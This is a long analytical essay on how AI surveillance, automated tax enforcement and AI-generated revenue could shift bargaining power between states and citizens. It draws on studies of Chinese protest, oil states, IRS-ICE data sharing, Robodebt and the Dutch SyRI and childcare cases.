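People are more willing to join a protest when they think the police can't pick them out. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether facial-recognition software weakens protest in China. They used records of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*.

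Local police bought more of this software, and more high-resolution cameras, in the three months after unrest in their area. It is hard to measure whether the software works, because police bought it in response to unrest, and places with a lot of it may have more unrest than others even if it does work.

Beraja and colleagues got around this problem by using the weather. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, local conditions such as rain and thunder help determine whether a protest happens in a given place too. They tested whether weather that favours unrest led to less unrest in places where police had already bought more software than in places where they had bought less.

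When a local police force had one standard deviation more software, the effect of such weather on unrest was about a quarter smaller. When police had bought both software and cameras, the effect was about half as large. Cameras alone made no clear difference. AI bought by other government departments also made no clear difference, which counts against the idea that some local governments had less unrest because they were better run.

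This is good evidence that the software helped suppress protest, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Police did not buy the software at random, and the estimate for software without cameras is only borderline significant in some versions of the analysis. Censorship may also affect which protests appear in the records. The researchers do not conclude that China owes its political stability mainly to AI, but the software they studied is several years old, and newer systems can probably do more.

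A government can adopt facial recognition or AI tax enforcement without the other, but the danger comes from combining them. Once the police use facial recognition to identify a protester, a tax authority that knows everything she earns could audit her, fine her or take money from her account. The threat of losing a business might deter many people who would risk a night in a cell.

Governments do reuse data in this way. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) studied six AI systems in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They found that the features enabling authoritarian practices included the centralisation of administrative data and its reuse for law enforcement and political punishment. Both democracies and autocracies had such features, in different combinations. The study can't show how common the problem is,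 because it chose systems already used for surveillance, policing or control of information.

### Officials who refuse orders

Rulers depend on others to collect taxes, guard buildings and arrest people. *Self-enforcing Constitutions and Economic Prosperity* (González de Lara, Greif and Jha, 2008) argues that this dependence restrains rulers more than the threat of a popular uprising does. The paper uses "administrators" for anyone who carries out a ruler's military, financial or legal decisions, including soldiers, tax farmers and self-governing towns. Administrators can resist more effectively than ordinary citizens, because their refusal also weakens the state that would punish them.

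Venice is their clearest example. From the ninth century, the city's free men elected a doge, who ruled for life with no formal limits on his power. Several doges tried to become dictators. They usually targeted the great families who helped run the city, not the population at large, and those families usually defeated them. The families gradually took over government through a system of councils. After the last attempt at dictatorship, in 1355, executioners carrying swords followed the doge in official processions to remind him that he was under the law too.

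Administrators tend to protect themselves first. By the end of the thirteenth century, the great families of Venice could impose their will on everyone else. They made membership of the Great Council hereditary and used their control of overseas trade to get richer. In Poland-Lithuania, nobles limited their king's power but passed laws that led to serfdom.

González de Lara and her co-authors also disagree with North and Weingast about England. They argue that property was already fairly safe before the Glorious Revolution because the Crown needed property owners to help it govern. In their view, the Civil War had little effect on land prices and interest rates because people did not expect a royal victory to put property at risk. Their argument fits the history of the self-taxing towns, whose control over collection helped them win seats in Parliament. But their paper is short, and they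 acknowledge that the role of administrators in modern countries still needs proper study.

One of their modern examples is Spain's attempted coup of 1981, when soldiers refused to support a rebellious officer. After the dictatorship, reformers had favoured a conscript army because most of its soldiers would have gained nothing from the old regime. King Juan Carlos's televised opposition surely mattered too.

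*The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* (Dragu and Polborn 2021) gives two reasons why an official might risk refusing an illegal order. She may fear that the next government will punish her for breaking the law, and she may expect her colleagues to refuse too. In both cases, her choice depends on how long she expects the ruler to stay in power. If she expects him to be gone in a year, obeying seems likely to hurt her career.

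A ruler who automates his tax administration relies less on inspectors who might refuse an order because they fear prison or damage to their careers. He needs the cooperation of fewer people and can choose them more carefully. Leaks also become less likely. Suppose he wants to audit everyone who donates to the opposition, and each person involved has a 1% chance of revealing the plan. The chance that at least one of them talks is about 87% with 200 inspectors and about 5% with five engineers. Large firms likewise find it hard to keep false books, because many people would have to stay silent.

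Less dependence on officials can also be good for citizens. Bullock and colleagues count it as a benefit if AI systems reliably carry out what a legislature decides, because human agencies can have goals of their own. China's emperors could not stop county officials from extorting money, and many peasants would have welcomed a machine that didn't extort them. But such software could just as reliably carry out the orders of someone who has pushed the legislature aside. Whether automation helps citizens therefore depends on who can give the orders and whether anyone can take that power away.

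Tax authorities still rely on people for most audits and decisions, so citizens have not lost much of this protection yet. Police forces may already rely less on people. In the Chinese study, they hired fewer people in the year after they bought facial-recognition software, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* makes the same point about armies, but notes that autonomous weapons would still need supplies, maintenance and organisation. The people providing these could still refuse, but they would be far fewer than the soldiers in a conscript army.

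### A state can also be too weak

Citizens can suffer from a weak state as well as a strong one. Bullock and colleagues draw on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who place free societies in a "narrow corridor" between two kinds of state. A "despotic Leviathan" is too strong for society to restrain, and an "absent Leviathan" is too weak to keep order, protect rights or provide basic services. A country stays in the corridor only if the state and society keep pace with each other.

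On this view, cheap tax enforcement could move a country towards freedom or away from it. A government that can't afford judges or police may protect people's rights better once it can collect taxes, while one that already dominates its citizens would use the same money and information to dominate them further. AI could also weaken the state if companies, criminals and private groups learn to use it faster than officials do.

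Bullock and colleagues also worry about laws that work only because nobody enforces them fully. In their example, most drivers roll slowly through a stop sign when the junction is empty, and the police rarely care. Tesla's self-driving software learned to do the same from human drivers, and in 2022 the American road-safety regulator had the company recall it. Tax law has plenty of similar cases, such as a teenager who doesn't declare her babysitting money. Perfect enforcement might push legislators to repeal rules that nobody wants applied strictly, but only if they have to care what people think.

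The corridor is a useful reminder that weak states can be dangerous, but it provides no way to measure how close a country is to either edge. Almost any outcome would fit it in hindsight, so we can't use it to judge how much tax enforcement is too much.

### When better enforcement helps citizens

A wage earner may have little reason to defend tax evasion. She can't evade much herself, and when others do, she pays more tax or gets worse services.

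Suppose workers and business owners each earn 50, and the government needs 24. Workers can hide nothing, while owners hide 40% of their income, so taxable income is 80. The government needs a tax rate of 30%, and workers pay 15 while owners pay 9. If AI cuts the share that owners hide to 10%, taxable income rises to 95 and the rate falls to about 25%. Workers then pay 12.6 and owners pay 11.4.

The workers gain 2.4 only if the government lowers the rate. If it keeps charging 30%, it collects 28.5, and the workers benefit only if it spends the extra 4.5 on something they want. Better local tax collection in Brazil and Colombia led to better services in places where voters chose their mayors. A ruler who faces no electoral pressure could keep the money.

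Workers also need the government to aim its software at the right people. Bullock and colleagues describe how the IRS has concentrated automated audits on people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. Their returns are simple enough for an older, rule-based system to check. This led to a high audit rate for poor people and disproportionately affected Black single mothers. More capable AI could handle the complicated returns of the rich, which would remove one technical reason for this imbalance but leave political ones, such as budget cuts.

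Finding evasion doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. Bullock and colleagues cite a field study of a model that detected fake firms for a tax department. Inspectors confirmed that the firms didn't exist, but the department followed up slowly and inconsistently. A government with good software but poor administration may learn a great deal about tax evasion and still collect little more tax than before.

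### Where the fourth premise is most likely to hold

In an established democracy, taxpayers who cannot hide their income seem to keep most of their other leverage for now. Most wage earners there can no longer hide income, yet they still have their votes, their courts and a legislature that can refuse taxes. The larger risk is that other uses of AI could slowly weaken protest and make the government less dependent on its officials, leaving citizens to rely more on elections to restrain it.

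A weak democracy has more to lose. Suppose a president has to win elections but can put pressure on judges and choose the head of the tax authority. Nearly every business has broken some tax rule, but if finding those breaches takes months of work, the president can use them against only a few opponents. Software that finds them all overnight would remove that limit. He could then go after the newspaper owner and the opposition's donors, and each case might be valid. If people became too afraid to fund the opposition, he wouldn't need to rig the count to win. Honest enforcement could also do the most good in such a country, because the government is likely to be short of money for schools and courts. The tax authority's independence therefore matters at least as much as the quality of its software.

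The premise comes closest to being true in an autocracy. People there can't vote their rulers out, so evasion, emigration, unrest and uncooperative officials are most of their leverage. AI could weaken all of these at once. People would mainly lose money and room to live without the state's attention, since they had no say over taxes to begin with. Some might be better off if software replaced officials who took bribes. An autocrat would still lose revenue if he taxed people so heavily that they stopped working and investing, so he would have a reason to limit taxes as long as he needed their work.

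## If the state needs its citizens' income less

Cheap enforcement makes it easier for a ruler to take citizens' income, while automation could make him need that income less. Either change could happen without the other, and they would leave citizens in quite different positions.

A state could use software to track every payment and still get almost all its revenue from taxes on wages. Nobody could hide income, but the government would lose money whenever a nurse fell ill or an engineer emigrated. It would have good reason to pay for hospitals and schools even if nobody could vote. American wage earners are already in a fairly similar situation, though they can vote.

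A state might have an ineffective tax office but get nearly all its tax revenue from three AI companies. A taxi driver there could hide every fare, but this would give her no bargaining power, because the government would barely notice her tax and would offer her nothing to get it. It would also lose very little revenue if she became too ill to drive.

The earlier invented example, in which taxpayers earned 100 and the ruler demanded 30%, can show both changes. Suppose automation cuts citizens' income to 20, AI firms earn the other 80, and the cost of collecting from citizens falls in proportion to their income.

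| | Largest concessions the ruler would make to citizens for willing payment | Extra tax he can take by force if citizens' incomes rise by a tenth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Costly monitoring, citizens earn 100 | 17 | 1.8 |
| Cheap monitoring, citizens earn 100 | 4 | 2.7 |
| Costly monitoring, citizens earn 20 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Cheap monitoring, citizens earn 20 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Cheap monitoring alone removes most of the citizens' leverage but raises the ruler's gain from their prosperity by half. Automation alone reduces their leverage by a similar amount and also removes most of the ruler's gain from their prosperity. If the ruler finds the AI firms' income as hard to collect as everyone's used to be, the 13.6 of leverage that citizens lose to automation passes to those firms.

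### Why a state might stop investing in people

*Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes people's explicit influence on a state, such as voting, from the implicit influence they have because the state needs them to work, pay taxes and fight. It cites South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments needed educated workers and some rule of law, and democracy followed after two generations.

A government that relied on taxes from AI firms would also lose less by taking away people's rights. According to the paper, such a state might still look well run, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. It might also keep holding elections, but with politicians relying on AI for advice about existing laws and which new ones to pass.

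A government that would lose less by removing rights doesn't necessarily have a reason to remove them. Politicians who need votes still have to please people who pay no tax, as they already do with many pensioners. The argument is stronger for governments that already want to escape elections than for those that merely have a new source of revenue.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) deliberately explores an unlikely worst case in which the new source of revenue changes politics. As people lose their jobs, income tax revenue falls while more people need welfare payments. The government must therefore "strike a deal" with the AI sector to get more from taxes on companies and capital, and the sector gains power over what the government funds.

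In Carvalho's account, rich and powerful people have always needed other people's labour. Even a feudal lord needed a steward, a blacksmith and peasants to grow his food. An owner of capable robots might not need anyone else's labour, and would then have no material interest in paying for public education or a universal basic income.

The same change could leave the state short of money. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory and pays tax on the factory's profits, its workers' wages and what the family buys with the proceeds. If the family converts the factory to make robots for its own use, to cook, clean and farm its land, no sale takes place and the government has nothing obvious to tax. So automation might make the state dependent on AI firms for revenue, or it might leave the state struggling to raise revenue from anyone.

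### How much can taxes on work raise?

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out the most that a tax on labour income can raise. They write α for capital's share of national income, so workers receive 1 − α. A second number, ε, measures how strongly people cut their work when they keep less of each extra dollar. Holding the amount of capital and the consumption tax fixed, the tax rate that raises the most money is

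1 / [1 + ε(1 − α)]

and the revenue it brings in, as a share of output, is

(1 − α) / [1 + ε(1 − α)]

As α approaches one, this revenue share approaches zero, however well the government enforces the tax. With ε set at 0.5 for illustration, the formulas give:

| Workers' share of output | Tax rate that raises the most | Most that the tax can raise, as a share of output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
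| 30% | 87% | 26% |
| 10% | 95% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 99.5% | 1% |

American taxes of all kinds total about 25% of output. If workers' share of output fell below about 29%, even the harshest possible tax on their earnings could not raise that much.

The result concerns shares, but AI could also make the economy much larger. If output grew tenfold while workers' share fell from 60% to 10%, they would earn two-thirds more than before, and the most a government could collect from them would roughly double. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that labour earnings could rise or fall in absolute terms. A ruler would presumably still take the money, but he would be less afraid of losing it if he had ten times as much coming from elsewhere. Taxpayers' leverage therefore probably depends more on the share they provide than on the amount.

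*Gradual Disempowerment* puts workers' share of American output at around 60% for over a century, so the claim that states will need their citizens' income less is still a forecast. Tax authorities, however, have been making that income easier to see for decades.

Korinek and Lockwood recommend that governments rely mainly on taxing consumption once work brings in little. A consumption tax would reach people who live on inherited wealth or shares as well as those who live on wages. If the United States raised all its current revenue this way, the rate would be about 37.5%.

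A consumption tax would make everyone a taxpayer, but not necessarily one the state needs. Suppose the government pays a woman a stipend of 100 and she spends all of it, including 20 in tax. If she refuses to shop, the government loses 20, but if it stops her stipend, it saves 80 after the lost tax. She has leverage as a taxpayer only if some of the money she spends comes from a source the government doesn't control.

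Korinek and Lockwood also consider a more extreme economy in which AI systems own all the capital and use much of the output for their own purposes. Taxing human consumption would miss most of that output, so the government has to tax the AI systems' capital directly. In the simplest version of their model, the best yearly rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4%. A higher rate would give people more now but leave less capital to grow. The calculation assumes that the government wants to maximise human welfare, but under the theory of the fiscal bargain we can't take that for granted.

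### Are oil states a guide?

Rentier states are the closest real parallel. In a 1970 study of Iran, Hossein Mahdavy observed that oil money made a government more independent of its citizens. Hazem Beblawi later added that only a few people help produce such income. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, trace how later writers turned Mahdavy's observation into the slogan "no representation without taxation".

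Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, found statistical evidence that countries more dependent on oil and mineral exports tended to be less democratic. Many later studies have found the same. Ross (2013), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, cites an analysis that pooled 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil had a robust negative effect on democracy. Among countries that were autocracies in 1960 or at independence, none with a high oil income had successfully become democratic.

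But countries with oil differ from others in many ways, and some of those differences might explain why they stayed autocratic. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to avoid this problem by following each country over time, using data that went back to 1800. As resource income rose in 53 countries that relied on natural resources, democracy declined in only eight, increased in 19, and showed no clear pattern in the other 26. They concluded that resources don't hold democracy back.

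Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and objected that comparing an oil state only with its own past leaves out what would have happened without oil. Oil states became a little more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other countries became much more so. From 1940 to 1980, oil-producing autocracies became democracies at almost the same rate as other autocracies. After 1980, autocracies without significant oil became democracies more than twice as often as oil producers.

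Andersen and Ross think the change came from governments taking control of the money. Until the late 1960s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better contracts on the companies, and by one estimate the governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. The timing fits, but Andersen and Ross admit they can't prove that nationalisation was the cause. Their estimates also depend on the year they assume the effect began. A large rise in oil income lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the dividing line is 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is 1984.

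In a later challenge, Smith and Waldner argue that any curse is mostly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that several of these are in the data only because they survived as small separate states. After correcting for this, they find no evidence of a general curse. Indonesia and Mexico became democracies despite their oil, and oil may even have helped some new democracies last.

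On balance, oil money seems to have helped some autocrats stay in power since about 1980, especially around the Persian Gulf. There is much less evidence that it destroys democracies. The United States and Canada remained democratic as their oil industries grew, and Ross considers the effect on existing democracies unsettled because so few of them are rich in oil. However, local studies in the United States, Brazil and Argentina find that windfalls of public money help elected officials stay in office longer. The evidence on both kinds of government matters for AI because its largest companies are in China, which is an autocracy, and the United States, which has competitive elections.

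Oil states are also evidence against Carvalho's prediction that elites would have no reason to fund a basic income. Their rulers often cut taxes and spend heavily on citizens to keep potential opponents quiet. Carvalho would reply that AI surveillance and robot police could make unrest too weak a threat for rulers to spend money preventing it. If that is wrong, people in an AI-funded state might live comfortably on money they have no say over. Holmes argues in *The AI curse* that such a society could keep people consuming while "hollowing out citizenship", because people would have nothing to withhold.

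### Who would hold the leverage that taxpayers lose?

A government that seizes an oil field can hire engineers and keep pumping, but an AI company can move its profits and some of its computing abroad. Carvalho describes how the company could place its intellectual property with an office in a tax haven, which would charge its subsidiaries elsewhere for using it. A government that seized a foreign company's local data centre would get the machines but might not get the next version of the model.

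Unlike oil reserves, AI firms can also make demands. Carvalho suggests they could cut off a disfavoured business, or do the equivalent of calling a national strike in a country that depends on their models. They might also quietly give a customer worse service, which would be hard to prove.

So AI companies may resemble the foreign oil companies of the 1950s more than the state oil companies that replaced them. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil did the most to keep autocrats in power after their governments captured the profits. A government that has to negotiate with AI firms for its revenue would be less free than a Gulf monarch, but the firms, not its citizens, would restrain it. A few large firms that can each negotiate alone, as the old French elites could, have little reason to ask for a parliament.

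This depends on the AI industry staying concentrated. Carvalho also considers a milder case in which advanced AI is cheap to develop and run anywhere. Every government could then have its own model, and no company could threaten a country by withdrawing one. Some profits might still go to a few large firms that build services on the models. But people would not regain the leverage they had as workers, because cheap AI could replace them just as well as expensive AI could.

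The companies need land, water, electricity and usually local permission for their data centres, which gives other people some leverage. Holmes cites a Gallup survey in which 71% of Americans opposed having a data centre built in their own area. Unlike a tax strike, refusing a data centre works even if the people refusing earn nothing. But the government can take land by compulsory purchase or remove local control over planning. Only people who live near a suitable site have this leverage, and a company may be able to build in the next county.

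Governments have leverage over the companies too, through regulation, contracts and control of the power grid. Carvalho expects the American government and its leading AI firms to grow so close that the boundary between them disappears. In that case neither would have much reason to seek the public's help against the other.

### Why the two problems need different remedies

Cheap enforcement will probably arrive before the state needs its citizens' income less, because it requires only better software and records that tax authorities largely have already. For a while the state would still get most of its revenue from taxing wages. If jobs then began to disappear, a government short of money might try to collect more from the people who still earned something, and they would have fewer ways to hide their income.

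If AI firms eventually paid most of the tax, the government could afford to ignore small earners, but it would still have its tax records and software. It might use them to decide who qualifies for a stipend. For people with no other income, that would give the government more power over them than a tax demand ever did. Citizens would have less bargaining power by then, so they have a better chance of winning lasting protections while the state still needs their work.

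The order could be different in a country with a weak tax office and a large new AI industry. Its government might never bother to build a system to track what ordinary people earn, much as some oil states never built one.

Limits on how officials use tax records address the danger from cheap enforcement, but they don't make a ruler depend on citizens. For that, citizens need a share of AI income that the ruler can't easily take back, or control over something the state or the AI firms can't do without.

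The remedies can also conflict. A weaker tax office might appeal to someone worried only about cheap enforcement, but it would struggle most with multinational AI companies, and the income it let citizens hide would no longer give them any leverage.

### Would a tax on AI use help?

A token is a word or piece of a word that a language model reads or produces, and AI companies often charge by the token. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes that researchers prioritise studying a tax on customers' token use. If a customer's tokens cost $1 and the rate is 10%, the AI company owes the government 10 cents. The country where the customer lives collects the tax, so a company gains little by moving its data centres or profits elsewhere. Argentina, for example, could tax the use of an American model even if it had no AI industry.

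Irwin and colleagues would apply their token tax only to final consumers, following Korinek and Lockwood's argument that taxing businesses' use of AI would discourage investment. An insurer that replaced a thousand clerks with software would therefore owe no token tax on the software's work. The government would have to recover the clerks' lost income tax from consumers or from the insurer's profits.

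Enforcement would rely on the cloud companies whose computers run the models, which would check the number of tokens an AI company reported against their own records. If this failed, the government could charge a standard amount based on average use of that type of model, or make the AI company show auditors how the model produced its output. Irwin and colleagues say the first two methods remain unsolved problems, so for now only the audit, the most intrusive of the three, would work. No cloud company could report people who run models on their own machines, so the paper suggests a register of advanced chips to help find them.

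Small countries might also struggle to keep the tax. The United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed digital services, and Irwin and colleagues suggest that a group of countries acting together could resist such pressure better.

A token tax could replace some lost revenue and give countries without AI companies a share of it, but it would do little for citizens' leverage. The AI company would send in the money, so a customer could withhold the tax only by giving up the service, which might be about as practical as giving up electricity. She might also not notice the tax in her subscription price, as with the hidden taxes in the Ugandan experiments. The government would come to depend on AI companies to pay the tax and on cloud companies to measure it, which would give both more leverage.

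Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass such a tax before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. The tax would not restore that incentive, so a later government could keep collecting the money and spend it on something else unless citizens could still stop it.

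## Institutions that could preserve citizens' leverage

Being able to hide cash sales gave a café owner leverage that didn't depend on any law, so the ruler couldn't repeal it. An institution that replaces this leverage is less secure, because legislators have to create it and a later government can abolish or ignore it.

Any such institution can be assessed by asking which lost leverage it replaces, how it works, what evidence supports it, how a ruler could get round it, and whether it gives citizens leverage or only protects them. A legislature that can refuse to renew a tax gives citizens leverage because it can withhold the tax from the ruler. A right of appeal can protect someone the tax office has wrongly accused, but it gives taxpayers as a group nothing to withhold.

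| Design | Lost leverage it replaces | Easiest way round it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taxes and budgets that expire | Refusing to pay | Keep collecting, or win control of the legislature |
| Monitoring powers that expire | Hiding income | Keep the old data and wait |
| Limits on sharing tax records | None directly, but they make it harder to punish voters, donors and protesters | Share the records before a court can act, or change the law |
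| Reasons, appeals and outside audit | Officials who question a bad order | Give way in single cases and carry on with the rest |
| An independent revenue authority | Officials who refuse a bad order | Appoint a loyal head or cut the budget |
| Tax statements and participatory budgeting | The feeling that the government owes taxpayers something | Put only small sums to a vote |
| Taxpayers' own AI | The cost of dealing with resistance | Demand payment before any appeal |

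### Taxes and budgets that expire

Britain's income tax is formally temporary. It expires every April, and Parliament has to impose it again. This lets members of Parliament refuse the tax on behalf of workers whose employers deduct it from their pay.

Such refusals have had mixed results. In 1625 the House of Commons offered Charles I the main customs duties for one year, although earlier kings had received them for life. The bill never became law, but Charles collected the duties anyway, and officials seized the goods of merchants who wouldn't pay.

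In 1862, the Prussian parliament refused to approve a budget because it opposed the king's army reforms. Otto von Bismarck, the new prime minister, governed without an approved budget for four years. Parliament could refuse to authorise spending but couldn't stop the revenue, because the constitution kept existing taxes in force until a new law changed them, and officials continued to collect them. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866, parliament approved the spending retroactively.

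The United States has a stronger rule for spending. Most federal agencies have to stop work if Congress doesn't vote them money, and a lapse in funding closed much of the government for 43 days in late 2025. Congress's threat to withhold money is therefore believable, but carrying it out mostly hurts people who rely on public services and employees who miss their pay. The income tax doesn't expire, so the government kept collecting it during the shutdown.

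Expiry dates on tax laws work best if they cover both the tax and the spending, and if collection stops by default when the law runs out. The default matters more when collection is automatic, because a program that deducts tax from wages will run until someone switches it off. When Bismarck kept collecting taxes after the Prussian parliament rejected his budget, he needed thousands of officials to go on working.

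### A power to match bank data that expires every two years

Legislatures can put an expiry date on monitoring powers too. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress gave American investigators a temporary power to demand business records. The National Security Agency used it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls, which the public learned in 2013 from documents Edward Snowden leaked. The power lapsed in 2015 when the Senate missed the renewal deadline, and Congress then renewed the power but ended the bulk collection. It lapsed again in 2020, although investigators could still use it in cases already under way.

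Congress had renewed the same power several times before the leak, when most members knew little about how the agency used it. So the expiry date helped only after legislators and voters learned how the agency used the power.

Suppose a law lets a tax authority match everyone's bank accounts against their tax returns, and the power expires every two years. In the earlier illustration with invented figures, cheap monitoring raised the ruler's annual net income from forced collection by 13, from 12 to 25. If bank matching accounts for the whole increase, losing the power would cost the executive 13 a year, and the legislature could ask for concessions worth up to that amount in return for renewal. Suppose the legislature then learns that the authority has used the data to pick out journalists for audit, and votes against renewal.

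If the executive accepts the legislature's vote not to renew the law, banks stop sending data on the day it expires. But the tax authority still has two years of records, which remain useful because most people keep the same account for much longer than that. The executive can therefore wait for a friendlier legislature, unless the law also makes the authority delete its records. In that case the government quickly starts losing revenue, and the executive has good reason to offer a concession, such as requiring a judge to approve any search for a named person.

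If the executive ignores the vote, it still needs banks to send the data. Each bank must weigh the tax authority's threats against the risk that its customers will sue. The law can make banks more likely to refuse by letting customers sue and by cancelling any tax demand that relies on data collected after the deadline. Judges could then block the demands one at a time even if the executive won't obey a general order. If the tax authority's computers draw data directly from the banks', nobody at a bank has to decide to send it, so bank refusal is no safeguard unless banks can cut the connection. If the executive ignores judges too, it can be stopped only if bank staff, tax officials or police refuse to cooperate, and automation reduces the number of people who could refuse.

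If one party controls both the executive and the legislature, renewal is almost a formality. A fixed expiry date still gives the opposition an occasion to attack the government's record, which is more useful if an auditor must first publish a report on how officials used the power. Requiring a two-thirds majority would give the opposition a veto, but a minority could also use that veto to protect tax evaders. And if an ordinary majority can amend the law, the ruling party can remove the expiry date, so the clause adds little to whatever protection elections and courts already provide.

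### Keeping tax records away from the police

Limits on sharing tax records make it harder for a government to punish people for voting, donating or protesting, though they don't give taxpayers anything to bargain with.

The United States has had such limits since 1976, when Congress made tax records confidential by default in response to the Nixon White House's harassment of people on its "enemies list". *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent* (Edwards, 2026), a federal appeals court opinion, explains the relevant exception. An agency investigating a crime unrelated to tax can send the IRS a written request for certain information. The request must give the taxpayer's name and address, the tax period, the agency's legal authority and its reason for asking. Only officials "personally and directly engaged" in the case may receive the information.

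Investigators generally need a judge's order to see the information on a taxpayer's return, but not to get her address. In a court brief, 115 members of Congress argued that the written conditions for releasing an address take the place of a judge, according to Thomson Reuters' *Members of Congress tell court IRS unlawfully gave ICE bulk addresses*. They also said that Congress had repeatedly rejected proposals to use tax data for immigration enforcement.

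In April 2025 the IRS agreed to give addresses to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that deports people. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026), ICE then sent the IRS a file on about 1.28 million people. The IRS compared the file with its own records, mostly by name and taxpayer number, and released 47,289 addresses to a single ICE employee.

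ICE was supposed to supply an address for each person, but the IRS accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, as if it were a postcode. Some addresses in the file read "Unknown Address". The IRS later estimated that ICE had supplied incomplete or insufficient addresses for less than 5% of the people whose addresses it released, which could be more than 2,000 people.

In February 2026 the appeals court found that the agreement itself was probably lawful, since the statute allows the IRS to release addresses if a request is valid. But in September another panel of the same court upheld a November 2025 order that stopped the IRS from sharing more records under the procedure it had actually used. Raymond (2026), in *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*, quotes Judge Cornelia Pillard's objection that the procedure "automates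 the review of millions of records without any individual review". When the government complained that the ruling hindered law enforcement, she answered that this was "a gripe with Congress, not the court".

The law worked as a limit partly because every request took tedious work. Spending ten minutes checking each of 1.28 million requests would take officials about 213,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 100 people. An AI agent could remove that obstacle by finding each person's current address, writing a suitable reason and checking the form in seconds. Congress could keep the limit effective by capping the number of requests or having a judge review them.

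The IRS's promises protected taxpayers much less than the statute did. The IRS could withdraw them, like the kings in North and Weingast's account. The IRS manual had stated that "requests for addresses only are invalid", and Brookings (2026) notes that people who filed with a special taxpayer number because they couldn't get a Social Security number had received assurances that the IRS wouldn't share their data. In the February case, the judges gave little weight to the IRS's earlier reading of the law because they had to interpret the statute themselves.

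The courts also acted late. A judge in Massachusetts ordered ICE in February 2026 not to use the addresses it already had, but the courts couldn't take them back. The government has appealed, arguing that the law authorises the policy and that the groups that sued have no right to do so (Shaw, 2026, *Gov urges 1st Circuit to lift block on IRS-ICE data sharing*). In mid-September the appeal was still pending, with a hearing due on 7 October. Members of Congress wrote letters, questioned the head of the IRS and introduced a resolution demanding records, but private groups had to bring the lawsuits.

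Some taxpayers responded in a traditional way, by withdrawing from the tax system. A Maryland accountant said more than 550 of her regular clients had not shown up by the April deadline, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Worried about exposure to ICE, more immigrants hold off filing taxes* (2026). Axios' *Mass. tax preparers brace for "chilling effect" among immigrants* (2026) reports a sharp fall in filings at a New Bedford nonprofit that is also one of the groups suing the government. Neither article measures the national effect. ITEP, an American tax research institute, estimates that each 10-percentage-point drop in undocumented immigrants' income tax compliance would cost the federal government $8.6 billion a year.

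The administration went ahead despite warnings about lost revenue. The Tax Policy Center's *The New ICE-IRS Data Sharing Agreement Has Three Problems* had pointed out in 2025 that some immigrants might move to informal jobs where nobody withholds tax. Leverage based on revenue doesn't restrain a ruler who wants deportations more than revenue.

### A court rejects a system for linking databases

Some governments combine many agencies' records in one system. The Dutch government's System Risk Indication (SyRI) linked records on taxes, benefits, work, housing and debts to flag people who might be committing fraud. Officials used it in a few poor neighbourhoods. They wouldn't reveal how it worked, and residents had no way to find out whether it had flagged them.

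Civil rights groups, a trade union and two well-known writers sued over SyRI. In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the rules behind it, and the government did not appeal. Mökander and Schroeder (2024) report in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* that linking personal data in this way breached the right to privacy under the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges also warned that the system might discriminate against poor people and immigrants, but it was too secret for anyone to check.

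The ruling didn't forbid linking databases in general. In 2024 the Dutch parliament approved a law that lets groups of public bodies, and sometimes companies, pool data to fight crime and fraud. Critics called it "Super SyRI", though it has more safeguards than the old system. The case made the government legislate more carefully and gave citizens another chance to object, but a government with a majority could still get much of what it wanted.

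### When appeals and audits fail

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used tax records to claim back welfare payments, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. It divided each person's yearly income into equal fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported while claiming benefits.

Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging spreads her A$13,000 over all 26 fortnights, so she seems to have earned A$500 a fortnight while reporting no income. The government would demand that she repay the apparent overpayment of benefits unless she could disprove it, often with payslips several years old.

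In this way the Australian government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after the government pursued them for debts.

People had a right of appeal, and some won. From 2017, tribunal members ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. But the tribunal didn't publish those rulings, and the government accepted each one while continuing to average everyone else's income. The national ombudsman investigated in 2017 and did not find the scheme unlawful, but the royal commission later found that officials had set out to mislead him. The scheme ended only after Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court with help from a legal aid service, and the government conceded in November 2019 that her debt had no legal basis.

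The Dutch childcare benefits scandal lasted even longer. The Dutch tax authority pays these benefits as well as collecting taxes. For years it treated parents as fraudsters over a missing signature or a small unpaid fee, and demanded the whole year's benefit back, often tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 it chose applications for closer checks using a self-learning model that counted a lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor. Among the tens of thousands of families harmed, many lost their savings or homes, and the authorities took more than a thousand of the children into care.

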